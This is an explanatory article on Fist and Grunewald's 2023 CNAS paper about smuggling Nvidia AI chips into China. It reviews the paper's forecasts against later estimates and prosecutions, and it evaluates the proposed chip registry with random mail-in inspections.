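# Fist and Grunewald's CNAS paper on preventing AI chip smuggling to China

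## The export controls and the argument of the 2023 paper

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centers. Unlike an ordinary computer processor, it performs a huge number of calculations at once, and only a few companies can manufacture one, as ABC News explains in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips, including the A100, the H100, the H200 and now the Blackwell family. In October 2022, the United States imposed controls on the sale of such chips to China, hoping to slow Chinese progress in AI. Chinese buyers still wanted the chips, and some continued to reach China.

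In 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They thought large-scale smuggling was plausible, roughly estimated how large it could get, and made four recommendations to the US government. Much of their argument depends on how the export controls worked in 2023 and how chips get from the factory to customers.

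### What the 2022 controls covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rules on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a license for export to China if it met two conditions (Grunewald and Aird, 2023, *AI chip smuggling into China*). It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to have a performance score of at least 4,800 trillion. The score is the number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on, so a chip doing 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers would score exactly 4,800 trillion. The A100 and H100 met both conditions, so they became controlled chips.

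The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by selling chips that met just one. It slowed the connection between chips, changed nothing else, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. Grunewald and Aird judged that these did not perform much worse than the originals. Chinese technology companies ordered about $5 billion worth of them in 2023.

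The controls also left a geographical gap. In 2023 Nvidia needed no license to sell a controlled chip to a distributor in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. US law forbids anyone to move the chip from there into China without a license, but by then the seller no longer has it. A Chinese company that bought H100s for a data center in Indonesia and used them from Beijing broke no law. Fist and Grunewald use "smuggling" only for chips that physically cross the Chinese border.

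### From factory to customer

TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates Nvidia's chips, and other companies, mostly in Asia, test, package and assemble them. Grunewald and Aird pieced this supply chain together from Nvidia's regulatory filings. They doubted that smugglers could take many chips out of it before sale, because Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to notice missing stock. They expected smugglers to pose as customers instead.

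Most customers want servers, the data-center computers that hold the chips, often eight to a machine. Server makers such as Supermicro build and sell these under their own brands. Distributors sell both chips and servers, usually in small lots, and their customers may never deal with Nvidia. Big buyers, such as cloud companies that rent out computing power, negotiate with Nvidia directly. Even when the order formally goes to a server maker, Nvidia decides who gets chips and when.

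A smuggler can therefore take one of two routes, each with different risks. Buying from distributors involves less vetting but yields few chips at a time, so it requires many shell companies, which have no real business and exist to hide the true buyer. Nvidia vets buyers more closely, but one convincing front company, with a small cloud business that serves real customers, might obtain thousands of chips. Fist and Grunewald based their numerical forecast on these two routes.

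BIS, the agency that would have to catch either kind of smuggler, was small. Grunewald and Aird counted about 550 staff, some 240 of them in enforcement, to cover every kind of export the bureau controls. In 2021, the year before the chip rules, its officers made about 1,000 end-use checks in 49 countries. These are visits to verify a buyer or to check that exported goods are where they should be, and nine in ten took place after shipment. BIS had nine export control officers abroad. The only one in Southeast Asia worked from Singapore and also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. All six countries were on Grunewald and Aird's list of the ten most likely smuggling routes.

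As far as Fist and Grunewald could tell, no US enforcement effort in 2023 specifically targeted AI chips. They estimated a roughly 70 percent chance that BIS would even suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of the flow passing 25,000 chips.

### Where the paper came from

Fist was a fellow at CNAS who had worked as a machine learning engineer and at an AI hardware company. Grunewald, a former programmer, was a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded the project. Their paper, published on October 24, 2023, largely condenses the much longer IAPS report that Grunewald had published with Michael Aird on October 4. Fist and Grunewald first wrote up the policy proposals in a private memo for policymakers. The IAPS report summarized six of them, and the CNAS paper has four.

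Fist and Grunewald returned to the subject in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 11, 2025). By then they could draw on press investigations and online sales listings, and they concluded that smuggling had probably grown large enough to undermine the controls significantly.

### Why they expected smuggling to grow

In 2023 Fist and Grunewald had no such evidence. Their best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips would enter China that year, and plausibly the low thousands. Traders in Shenzhen were selling small quantities, and someone had posted a video of four H100s, a model never legally on sale in China. Independent entrepreneurs, rather than state-backed networks, seemed to be doing most of the smuggling. The CNAS paper gives three reasons to think this would change.

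Demand for chips would grow as AI systems became more capable, because those systems would matter more to the Chinese state, industry and military, and the strongest ones take the most computing power to build. Fist and Grunewald compare China's position with that of Iran and North Korea, which smuggled equipment for their nuclear programs. The comparison is loose, as Grunewald and Aird said in the longer report. Chips are easier to move than nuclear goods because sensors can detect radioactive material but not a graphics processor. But they are harder to buy, because the best AI chips came from one company, while nuclear goods have many suppliers.

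A Chinese company that wants computing power also doesn't have to own chips, since it could rent them from a cloud provider abroad. Grunewald and Aird answered that a provider can cut off a customer overnight and that renting tends to cost more. Those are fair reasons to expect some smuggling, but they don't show how much of the demand would be for smuggled chips.

The gap between legal and banned chips also widens over time. The 2022 rules capped the performance of chips China could import at a fixed level, while chips elsewhere kept improving, with performance per dollar doubling about every two years. At that rate, a chip at the cap falls behind by a factor of four in four years and eight in six. Chinese chipmakers might have closed the gap, but they faced constraints that their foreign competitors did not, and Fist and Grunewald expected them to lag for years. The record up to 2025 supports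 that forecast. In the later CNAS paper, they looked at 22 notable models developed solely in China for which the hardware was publicly known, and found that developers had trained only two of them on Chinese chips.

The last reason is that there would be more controlled chips in the world. Forecasters expected AI chip sales to grow by about 30 percent a year, and a growing share of new products would be controlled if the threshold stayed fixed. With more chips in more places, smugglers would have more chances to divert some. Grunewald and Aird pointed out that a large H100 order from an unknown firm in Laos would have looked absurd in 2023. As such orders became more common across the region, a smuggler's order would stand out less.

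The widening gap and the growing stock both depend on the threshold staying fixed. If the US government raised the threshold as the best chips improved, the gap would stop widening and fewer new products would be controlled. The government was not obliged to keep the threshold fixed, and it has both raised and lowered it.

### How many smuggled chips are too many

Fist and Grunewald base their limit on smuggling on the needs of a single AI laboratory. In 2023 a frontier laboratory used thousands or tens of thousands of chips. By one outside estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, and Meta was building a cluster of 16,000. To keep pace with the United States, China would need enough chips for several laboratories. They therefore argue that the number of smuggled chips should stay well below what one laboratory needs, "on the order of tens or hundreds per year".

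That ceiling is very strict. Fist and Grunewald's own guess for 2023 had already reached it, before any of the growth they predicted. It is far below the 25,000 chips a year that Grunewald and Aird chose, "somewhat arbitrarily" in their words, as the amount that would partly void the controls, and below the 10,000 that the inspection scheme in the CNAS paper was designed to detect. It is perhaps best read as a goal. Fist and Grunewald add that enforcement would be worthwhile even if it missed that goal, since each obstacle makes it more expensive for China to keep up.

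The ceiling counts only smuggled chips, though, and how much those matter depends on what China can buy openly.

### What China could legally buy, 2023 to 2026

BIS tightened the rules on October 17, 2023, a week before the CNAS paper appeared. It dropped the condition about the connection between chips, which Nvidia had used to get around the rule, and brought the A800 and H800 under control, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts. It added a measure of performance for a given chip area, so a chip with a score as low as 1,600 trillion could be controlled. BIS also extended the license requirement to 43 more countries to make diversion through them harder. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip to fall below the new limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

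This must have considerably strengthened the motive to smuggle. Two weeks earlier, Grunewald and Aird had guessed that there would be almost no smuggling of A100s and H100s if China could get enough A800s and H800s. Now China could not legally get any A800s or H800s without a license.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which belongs to the same Hopper family as the H100 but was a weak substitute. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. In April 2025, the US government restricted the H20 as well. In June, Grunewald and Fist warned that smuggled chips might now make up a much larger share of China's new computing capacity. In July, the Trump administration told Nvidia that sales could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. This restored a legal supply of weak chips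 but left the incentive to smuggle strong ones about the same.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. BIS put this into a rule on January 13, 2026. It would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming that it would refuse. According to Tang and Tran, total shipments to China may not exceed half of those to US customers, the buyer may not resell the chips or let unauthorized outsiders use them remotely, and the chips must pass through a laboratory in the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff. Some researchers thought the rule would still let China buy nearly a million H200s.

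An approved company that can buy H200s legally has much less reason to pay a smuggler for H100s. The incentive to smuggle remains for military-linked buyers that could not pass the screening and for anyone who wants Blackwell chips, which stayed off limits. Tang and Tran also doubt that US officials can check what happens to the chips once they are in China.

Since then, Beijing's limits have often been tighter than Washington's. The Chinese government wants its companies to use domestic chips and has approved imports sparingly. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July 2026. The first arrived in August under Chinese import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to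 be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each company thus received more than ten times the number of smuggled chips that Fist and Grunewald would have tolerated for all of China in a year. Their ceiling on smuggling matters little for chips of the H200's class while such sales continue.

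Licensed chip sales to China may not continue. On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25, was no longer shipping them, and had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Reuters had also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to bring them in. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figure. At the roughly $35,000 that an H100 cost in 2023, the chips would be worth about $21 billion, so either Nvidia has not yet booked most of them as sales or the count is too high.

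The halt's effect on smuggling is harder to predict than that of a US ban. A company that Washington has approved but Beijing has refused might go to a smuggler, but it might just as easily buy from Huawei or put its H200s in a data center abroad and use them remotely.

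## How many chips could be smuggled, and how many were

In their 2023 CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of AI chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would be smuggled into China that year. They separately forecast that smugglers could bring in thousands to tens of thousands each year if they made a concerted effort and US enforcement stayed as it was. Neither figure is an estimate of the actual flow in later years. Researchers could only attempt that once journalists and prosecutors had found some of the smugglers.

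The forecast rests on a model that Grunewald and Aird built for the longer IAPS report. They set it in 2025 because smugglers would need time to organize, and because chips were so scarce in 2023 that even a well-run network would have struggled to buy many. They also assumed that the Chinese state would back the smuggling or at least tolerate it, so smugglers would only have to get past officials outside China. For each of two routes, they listed the factors that determine how many chips get through, and gave most of them a best guess and a range. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain factor, multiplies all the factors together, and repeats this many times to give a range of outcomes.

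### Small orders through shell companies

In one scenario, shell companies in countries such as Malaysia and Vietnam pose as AI start-ups, trading firms or biotech companies and buy chips from distributors. The smugglers then relabel the chips as ones not subject to export controls and send them, probably by air, to a trading company in China.

Nvidia's website listed 21 distributors in the ten countries that seemed most suitable for smuggling, and Grunewald and Aird expected 1.7 times as many by 2025. They assumed that 60 percent of distributors would be selling to smugglers at any time, that each of these would sell to three shell companies, and that each shell company would buy 100 chips a year. They expected about 2 percent of the chips to be lost. Their published estimate for 2025 is a median of 1,500 smuggled chips, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 190,000.

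These inputs don't seem to produce that median. Multiplying them gives 21 × 1.7 × 0.6 × 3 × 100 × 0.98, or about 6,300 chips, four times the published figure. A simulation's median can differ from the product of the best guesses, but the two should be close here because the ranges extend about as far above those guesses as below them, in proportional terms. If the factors are independent, combining their ranges gives an interval of roughly 220 to 180,000. The upper end is close to the published one, but the lower end is about twenty times higher than the published one. The simulation may therefore have included more kinds of failure than the written assumptions do, but those assumptions don't explain the gap.

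### Bulk orders through a cloud company

In the other scenario, a cloud company in a country such as Indonesia or Thailand rents out some of its chips and sends the rest to China. It can't send them all, because a data center with few customers, low power consumption and no maintenance requests would look suspicious. An export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that the scheme sounded feasible and could go unnoticed for years.

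If two front companies each buy 8,000 chips a year and divert 80 percent of them, and 98 percent of those arrive, the total is about 12,500 chips a year (2 × 8,000 × 0.8 × 0.98), near the published median of 14,000. The 95 percent interval runs from 900 to 210,000. It is wide mostly because of two guesses, the average number of fronts (0.4 to 14) and the size of their orders (1,000 to 60,000 chips a year). Grunewald and Aird kept the orders below 100,000 because they thought a front would avoid buying enough to make the news.

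The cloud route would also be cheaper. Grunewald and Aird estimated that it would add about $580 to the cost of a chip, compared with $4,700 for the shell companies. An H100 cost about $35,000 at the time. Both estimates exclude the smugglers' profit. Shipping costs almost nothing per chip, since a single large cargo plane could carry about 550 servers, or 4,400 chips, by weight. Grunewald and Aird concluded that the expense would probably not deter anyone. The reporting on 2024 supports this conclusion. According to the 2025 CNAS paper, smuggled chips did not cost much more than chips bought legally in the United States, and they arrived within weeks.

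### The combined forecast

Overall, Grunewald and Aird forecast that smugglers could bring 5,500 chips into China in 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 150 to 200,000 and about a 20 percent chance of more than 25,000. They chose this figure by judgment rather than calculating it from the two scenarios' medians. They set it well below the median for the cloud route because they considered both scenarios optimistic for the smugglers and had a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks.

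The top of the interval is more than a thousand times the bottom, so it rules out very little. Fist and Grunewald acknowledged this in the shorter paper, where they asked readers to take the estimates mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was plausible. It is also unclear what the forecast was. In 2025 they recalled it as a 50 percent chance of more than 12,500 chips in 2024. That number is over twice the one in the IAPS report and applies to a year earlier.

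### The routes and the cases

US prosecutors have since described networks that resemble the shell-company route. In November 2025, they unsealed an indictment against four people who allegedly bought Nvidia chips for China through a Florida company called Janford Realtor. Despite its name, the company never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). One defendant allegedly supplied chips through an electronics company in Alabama, and the group allegedly sent them to China via Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors say 400 A100s left the country between October 2024 and January 2025, and investigators stopped two later exports, one of 50 H200s and one of ten supercomputers containing H100s. If the allegations are true, Janford's purchases fall within Grunewald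 and Aird's range of 10 to 1,000 chips a year for a shell company.

In a larger case, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months, using false shipping papers and more than $50 million transferred from China.

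Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan in connection with the scheme. Gong's workers allegedly removed Nvidia's labels from chips in American warehouses and replaced them with labels for "Sandkyan", a company that did not exist. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabeled chips and agreed that the inspectors would not say the goods were bound for China. The Wire China reports that both men pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston.

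The chips in both cases came from inside the United States. Janford's alleged supplier was in Alabama, and participants in the Hao Global network bought from US suppliers, according to court filings cited in FOX 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. The 2023 model doesn't include this route because Grunewald and Aird assumed that smugglers would buy in third countries. They had considered domestic purchases but thought them less promising for a smuggler, because US customs seemed more likely than customs elsewhere to catch an illegal shipment, and because chipmakers could more easily check American buyers and BIS could more easily investigate them.

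The cases show that people tried it anyway, but not how common it is. If BIS is better at investigating American buyers, they will be overrepresented among the people it catches. Federal authorities have also arrested a California company owner whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million in Nvidia servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

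Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, is the nearest match for the cloud route, though the evidence against it comes from journalists, not an indictment. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, quotes Bloomberg's findings. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but that when Nvidia cataloged the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000.

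That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, some of which might have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not catalog. Epoch AI therefore allows for anything from none to all of them having reached China. If all of them did, Megaspeed diverted about 37 percent of its purchases. That is a smaller share than Grunewald and Aird expected a front company to divert, but of a far larger number of chips. It would also mean they were wrong to think that a company with so much to hide would keep its orders out of the news. If none of the chips reached China, the case provides no evidence about the cloud route.

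A deal that The Information uncovered fits neither scenario neatly. According to the 2025 CNAS paper, a company in eastern China wanted 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented data center space so that the servers would be in place if Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later, the chips went to China. The company had no real cloud business, yet it obtained 24 times as many chips in one order as a shell company was expected to buy in a year under the model.

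### Estimates of the actual flow

In June 2025, Fist and Grunewald estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 percent of the AI training capacity China acquired that year.

They kept the two routes but based their estimate for the first on sellers in China instead of buyers abroad. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers openly advertising controlled chips, so they assumed there were between 38 and 150. They assumed that the average seller moved between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year each, or nearly 120,000 chips a year in total. They put a 95 percent chance on this route being in use in 2024 and a 20 percent chance on the cloud route being in use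 alongside it.

There is some reason to doubt the estimate of sales per seller. Fist and Grunewald found that the average seller in the news reports sold about 200 chips a year, which is also the bottom of their range (17 a month, or 204 a year). At that rate, 75 sellers would have sold only 15,000 chips. The higher figure depends on a few very large sellers. There is some evidence for these, including reports of single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, but as Fist and Grunewald note, journalists are more likely to hear about big deals than small ones.

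Fist and Grunewald also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for individual chips. The listings that gave stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual chips, which would imply about 100,000 chips in total if the other listings had similar stock. This agrees well with the model, but some of the listings were probably fake, and different sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

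Epoch AI's median estimate, published in April 2026, is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. Janford's 400 A100s, for example, count as 126. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI added up the public smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may not have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median estimate of 530,000.

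Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Supermicro servers make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that a contractor has since pleaded guilty in the Supermicro case.

The adjustment for undetected smuggling is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's best guess, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of the diverted chips have been detected, with a range from 10 to 80 percent (a footnote has 60). If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China and were a quarter of the total, the total would be 600,000. If they were a tenth, it would be 1.5 million, and if they were four-fifths, it would be less than 200,000.

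Epoch AI's other method starts with chips on sale in China and relies heavily on the 2025 CNAS paper. For 2024, Epoch AI uses the paper's range for the number of sellers, and it generally uses the paper's range for how much each one sells. It raises the upper limit on sales for April to July 2025, when the United States had restricted the H20 and the Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arranged smuggling without a broker. The resulting median is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

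The closeness of the two results offers little reassurance, because the top of each interval is about nine or ten times the bottom, so the two were almost bound to overlap. Epoch AI averaged them draw by draw, with more weight on the diversion estimate. It points out that averaging distributions of this shape raises the median and narrows the interval. The narrowing is justified only to the extent that the two methods make independent errors, but they draw on some of the same reporting and probably count some of the same chips.

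After the CNAS estimate and before Epoch AI's, Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used the CNAS figure for 2024 to project the number of chips smuggled in 2025. The table gives each estimate in chips, not H100-equivalents. All intervals are 90 percent except the one for the 2023 forecast, which is 95 percent.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, forecast from 2023 | | 5,500 (150 to 200,000) |
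| CNAS, 2025 | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | |
| ChinaTalk | | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |

The last three rows are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took half of its method from it. If Fist and Grunewald overestimated how many chips a typical Chinese seller sells, all three are probably too high. The best independent support is Epoch AI's count of diverted chips, which reached about 157,000 from public allegations alone. Even that support depends on what happened to the Supermicro and Megaspeed chips.

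Nvidia did not estimate the scale of the smuggling in its replies to the smuggling reports, as quoted in the 2025 CNAS paper. The company said it insists that customers and partners follow the export rules, and it said illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit."

### Why the 2023 forecast was low

Grunewald and Aird's median was far too low, unless the later estimates are badly wrong. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is about fifty times as high and lies above Grunewald and Aird's 95 percent interval. Their distribution implies only about a 6 percent chance of more than 100,000 chips.

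Fist and Grunewald built the model before BIS restricted the A800 and H800, and did not expect large-scale smuggling until Nvidia released its next generation of chips. This better explains a low estimate of what smugglers would do than a low forecast of what they could do, since the forecast already assumed a determined effort. But the number of shell companies and the size of their orders were guesses about how hard people would try, and people try harder when they have no legal alternative.

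The growth in chip production probably mattered more to how many chips could be smuggled. Nvidia was expected to ship about 550,000 H100s in 2023 and planned to make 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Grunewald and Aird knew this and allowed for more distributors, but they still assumed each shell company would buy about 100 chips a year, reasoning that distributors held little stock and larger orders would stand out. Their inputs imply about 64 active shell companies, close to the 75 sellers in the 2025 model. Nearly all of the difference between the two models comes from how many chips each company or seller handles, about 100 a year in the first model and 1,560 in the second.

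Grunewald and Aird also pictured the Chinese state sponsoring, or at least endorsing, smuggling on this scale. The press investigations mostly describe brokers and traders working for profit. These sellers need little protection from the state, because selling controlled chips is not illegal in China.

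## A chip registry with random inspections

In 2023 BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported AI chips were supposed to be. Fist and Grunewald's first recommendation in the CNAS paper was a chip registry, a government record of who owns each exported controlled chip. BIS would test the registry by inspecting a few chips at random. In their longer report, Grunewald and Aird were highly confident in only two proposals, the registry and a larger budget for BIS.

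### How the scheme would work

Exporters would need a license for controlled chips, but BIS would grant applications unless it had a reason to refuse. In return, exporters would report who received each chip. BIS already collected similar reports on exports of some high-performance computers. Later owners would have to report reselling, losing or destroying a chip.

Every two weeks, BIS would draw random ID numbers from the registry and tell the owners to mail in those chips at short notice. The chips would go to offices of the US Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's trade promotion arm, which has about 30 suitable branches worldwide. Staff would check each chip's ID with a plug-in scanner, look for tampering with a high-resolution camera, and use the package receipt to confirm that the chip came from the right place. They would send the chip back within a day or two.

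The inspection deadline has to be short enough that only a chip already in the country could arrive on time. Fist and Grunewald assume that bringing a chip back from China or Russia would be too difficult or too easy to detect.

If a chip didn't arrive or failed the inspection, BIS could investigate its current and previous owners, visit the current owner's premises, or temporarily bar that owner from buying more chips. A failure would only be a reason to look further, since honest owners also miss deadlines and lose track of equipment.

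### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the registry lists S chips and smugglers have taken N of them to China. A chip drawn at random has a probability of N/S of being one of the smuggled ones, and 1 − N/S of being where it should be. If BIS draws n chips, the probability that all of them are in place is (1 − N/S) multiplied by itself n times. For BIS to have a probability p of drawing at least one smuggled chip, this must equal 1 − p:

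(1 − N/S)ⁿ = 1 − p

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives the formula in the paper:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Fist and Grunewald estimated that about 1 million controlled chips were outside the United States in 2023, and they wanted a 90 percent chance of noticing if 10,000 had gone missing. That requires ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or 229 random inspections. To have the same chance in any six-month period, BIS would need about 460 inspections a year. The paper rounds this up to 500 a year, or one chip in 2,000.

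If there were ten times as many chips in the world, each random inspection would be a tenth as likely to select one of the same 10,000 missing chips, so BIS would need ten times as many inspections. It would also need more inspections to detect smaller losses.

| Controlled chips abroad | Smuggled chips to detect | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 460 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 4,600 |
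| 1 million | 500 | 9,200 |
| 10 million | 500 | 92,000 |

The calculation assumes that all the smuggled chips are already missing at the first draw. If smugglers instead took 10,000 chips at a steady rate over six months, BIS would have only about a 70 percent chance of drawing one of them by the end of that period. But the missing chips would stay on the registry, so later draws could still select them.

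### What it would cost

Fist and Grunewald estimate that the program would cost about $10.9 million a year with 500 inspections and $11.8 million with 5,000. Nearly all of the cost is fixed. Employing three people at headquarters and one in each of 30 offices would cost $9.9 million, at $300,000 per person including overheads. A stock of 100 replacement chips to lend to owners during inspections would add $800,000 a year, and scanners and cameras would add $120,000. Each inspection would cost another $200, although the shipping and staff time that the paper itemizes add up to only $150.

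To check their cost estimate, Fist and Grunewald looked at another new BIS program, which cost about $330,000 per position. At that rate, 33 positions would cost $10.9 million. The comparison supports the assumed cost per employee but not the assumed number of employees.

A pilot could cost less than $1 million if BIS built the registry and used some of its existing end-use checks to inspect the chips. The full program could carry out 30,000 inspections a year. Fist and Grunewald say this would be enough for 70 million chips, though their formula gives about 65 million.

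### What the inspections would miss

Fist and Grunewald set a ceiling of tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year, but a program designed to detect 10,000 missing chips couldn't show whether smuggling had stayed below it. They defend the 10,000 figure by arguing that a large Chinese AI cluster needs many thousands of chips, so the program only has to reveal whether large-scale smuggling is happening. With 10 million chips abroad, detecting 500 missing ones would take three times the planned capacity.

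More inspection capacity might not be very expensive. The plan allows each office 1,000 inspections a year, but at ten minutes each, these would take only about 170 hours. By the paper's figures, 92,000 inspections would add roughly $18 million a year, provided the 30 offices could handle the work.

A small smuggler would have a good chance of escaping detection under the basic version. Someone who diverted 400 chips, as prosecutors say the Janford network did, would have about an 18 percent chance of having any of them selected for inspection in a year. But those chips probably wouldn't have been in the registry, because it would list legal exports, and the Janford and Hao Global networks allegedly bought chips inside the United States and shipped them out illegally. To cover that route, BIS would have to register domestic sales too, which would make the registry much larger.

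Owners could also lie to the registry. A smuggler could report a chip as destroyed, or as sold to a shell company that then disappeared. BIS would have to look for suspicious numbers of such reports, because random inspections can't cover a chip that is no longer on the list.

The formula would be less reliable if honest owners sometimes failed inspections. If 1 percent of them failed to send in a chip for innocent reasons, BIS would see about two failures in every 229 inspections without any smuggling, the same number that 10,000 smuggled chips would produce. BIS could only tell innocent failures from smuggling by following up each one.

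Fist and Grunewald suggest aiming more inspections at risky buyers and fewer at trusted companies such as large cloud providers. If BIS could rule out 9 million of 10 million chips, and all 500 smuggled chips were among the remaining million, it would need 9,200 inspections instead of 92,000. But smugglers would try hard to get onto the trusted list. The paper also suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer while such sales remain a small part of the market, which would give smugglers a reason to buy eight at a time.

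The owner may also have to take a whole server, usually holding eight chips, out of use to remove one for inspection. Fist and Grunewald reply that data centers do this all the time. They estimate that about 5 percent of AI chips fail each year, or 100 in every 2,000, while BIS would inspect only one in 2,000. Their estimate is rough, because they took the failure rate of about 0.9 percent implied by the A100's specification and multiplied it by five, as chips in an older supercomputer had failed about five times as often as specified. On Nvidia's most favorable figure, 13 chips in 2,000 would fail each year, still far more than BIS would inspect. But if BIS inspected 92,000 of 10 million chips, inspections would outnumber failures on that figure.

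### The Supermicro case

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people linked to the server maker Supermicro. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of the Taiwan office, directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of these servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they don't give an exact total for the two years. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker and contractor, allegedly helped arrange and conceal the shipments.

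As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that the buyer would seem to have enough data center space.

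In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say that the team was counting non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again in December for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Prosecutors say security cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to move serial number labels onto them and their boxes. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

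Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, AsiaOne reports. He is under home detention, has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, and is due to be sentenced on September 8, 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial was due to begin in March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*), but EconoTimes now gives May 3, 2027 as his court date. Chang remains at large, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

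If the allegations are true, Supermicro's screening failed because insiders could overrule it, and its audit failed because the auditors accepted replicas in the buyer's warehouse as real servers. It is less clear that the government inspection failed. Prosecutors say Sun tried to deceive the officer but do not say he succeeded, and they charged him three months later.

Random mail-in inspections would have avoided part of this problem. BIS would have chosen the chips without relying on Supermicro's staff, and a scanner that reads a chip's electronic ID would have detected a replica even if it had the right label. If each of the 2,107 servers was supposed to hold eight chips, the buyer was responsible for about 17,000. At one inspection per 2,000 chips, BIS would have asked for about eight a year, and would almost certainly have asked for at least one.

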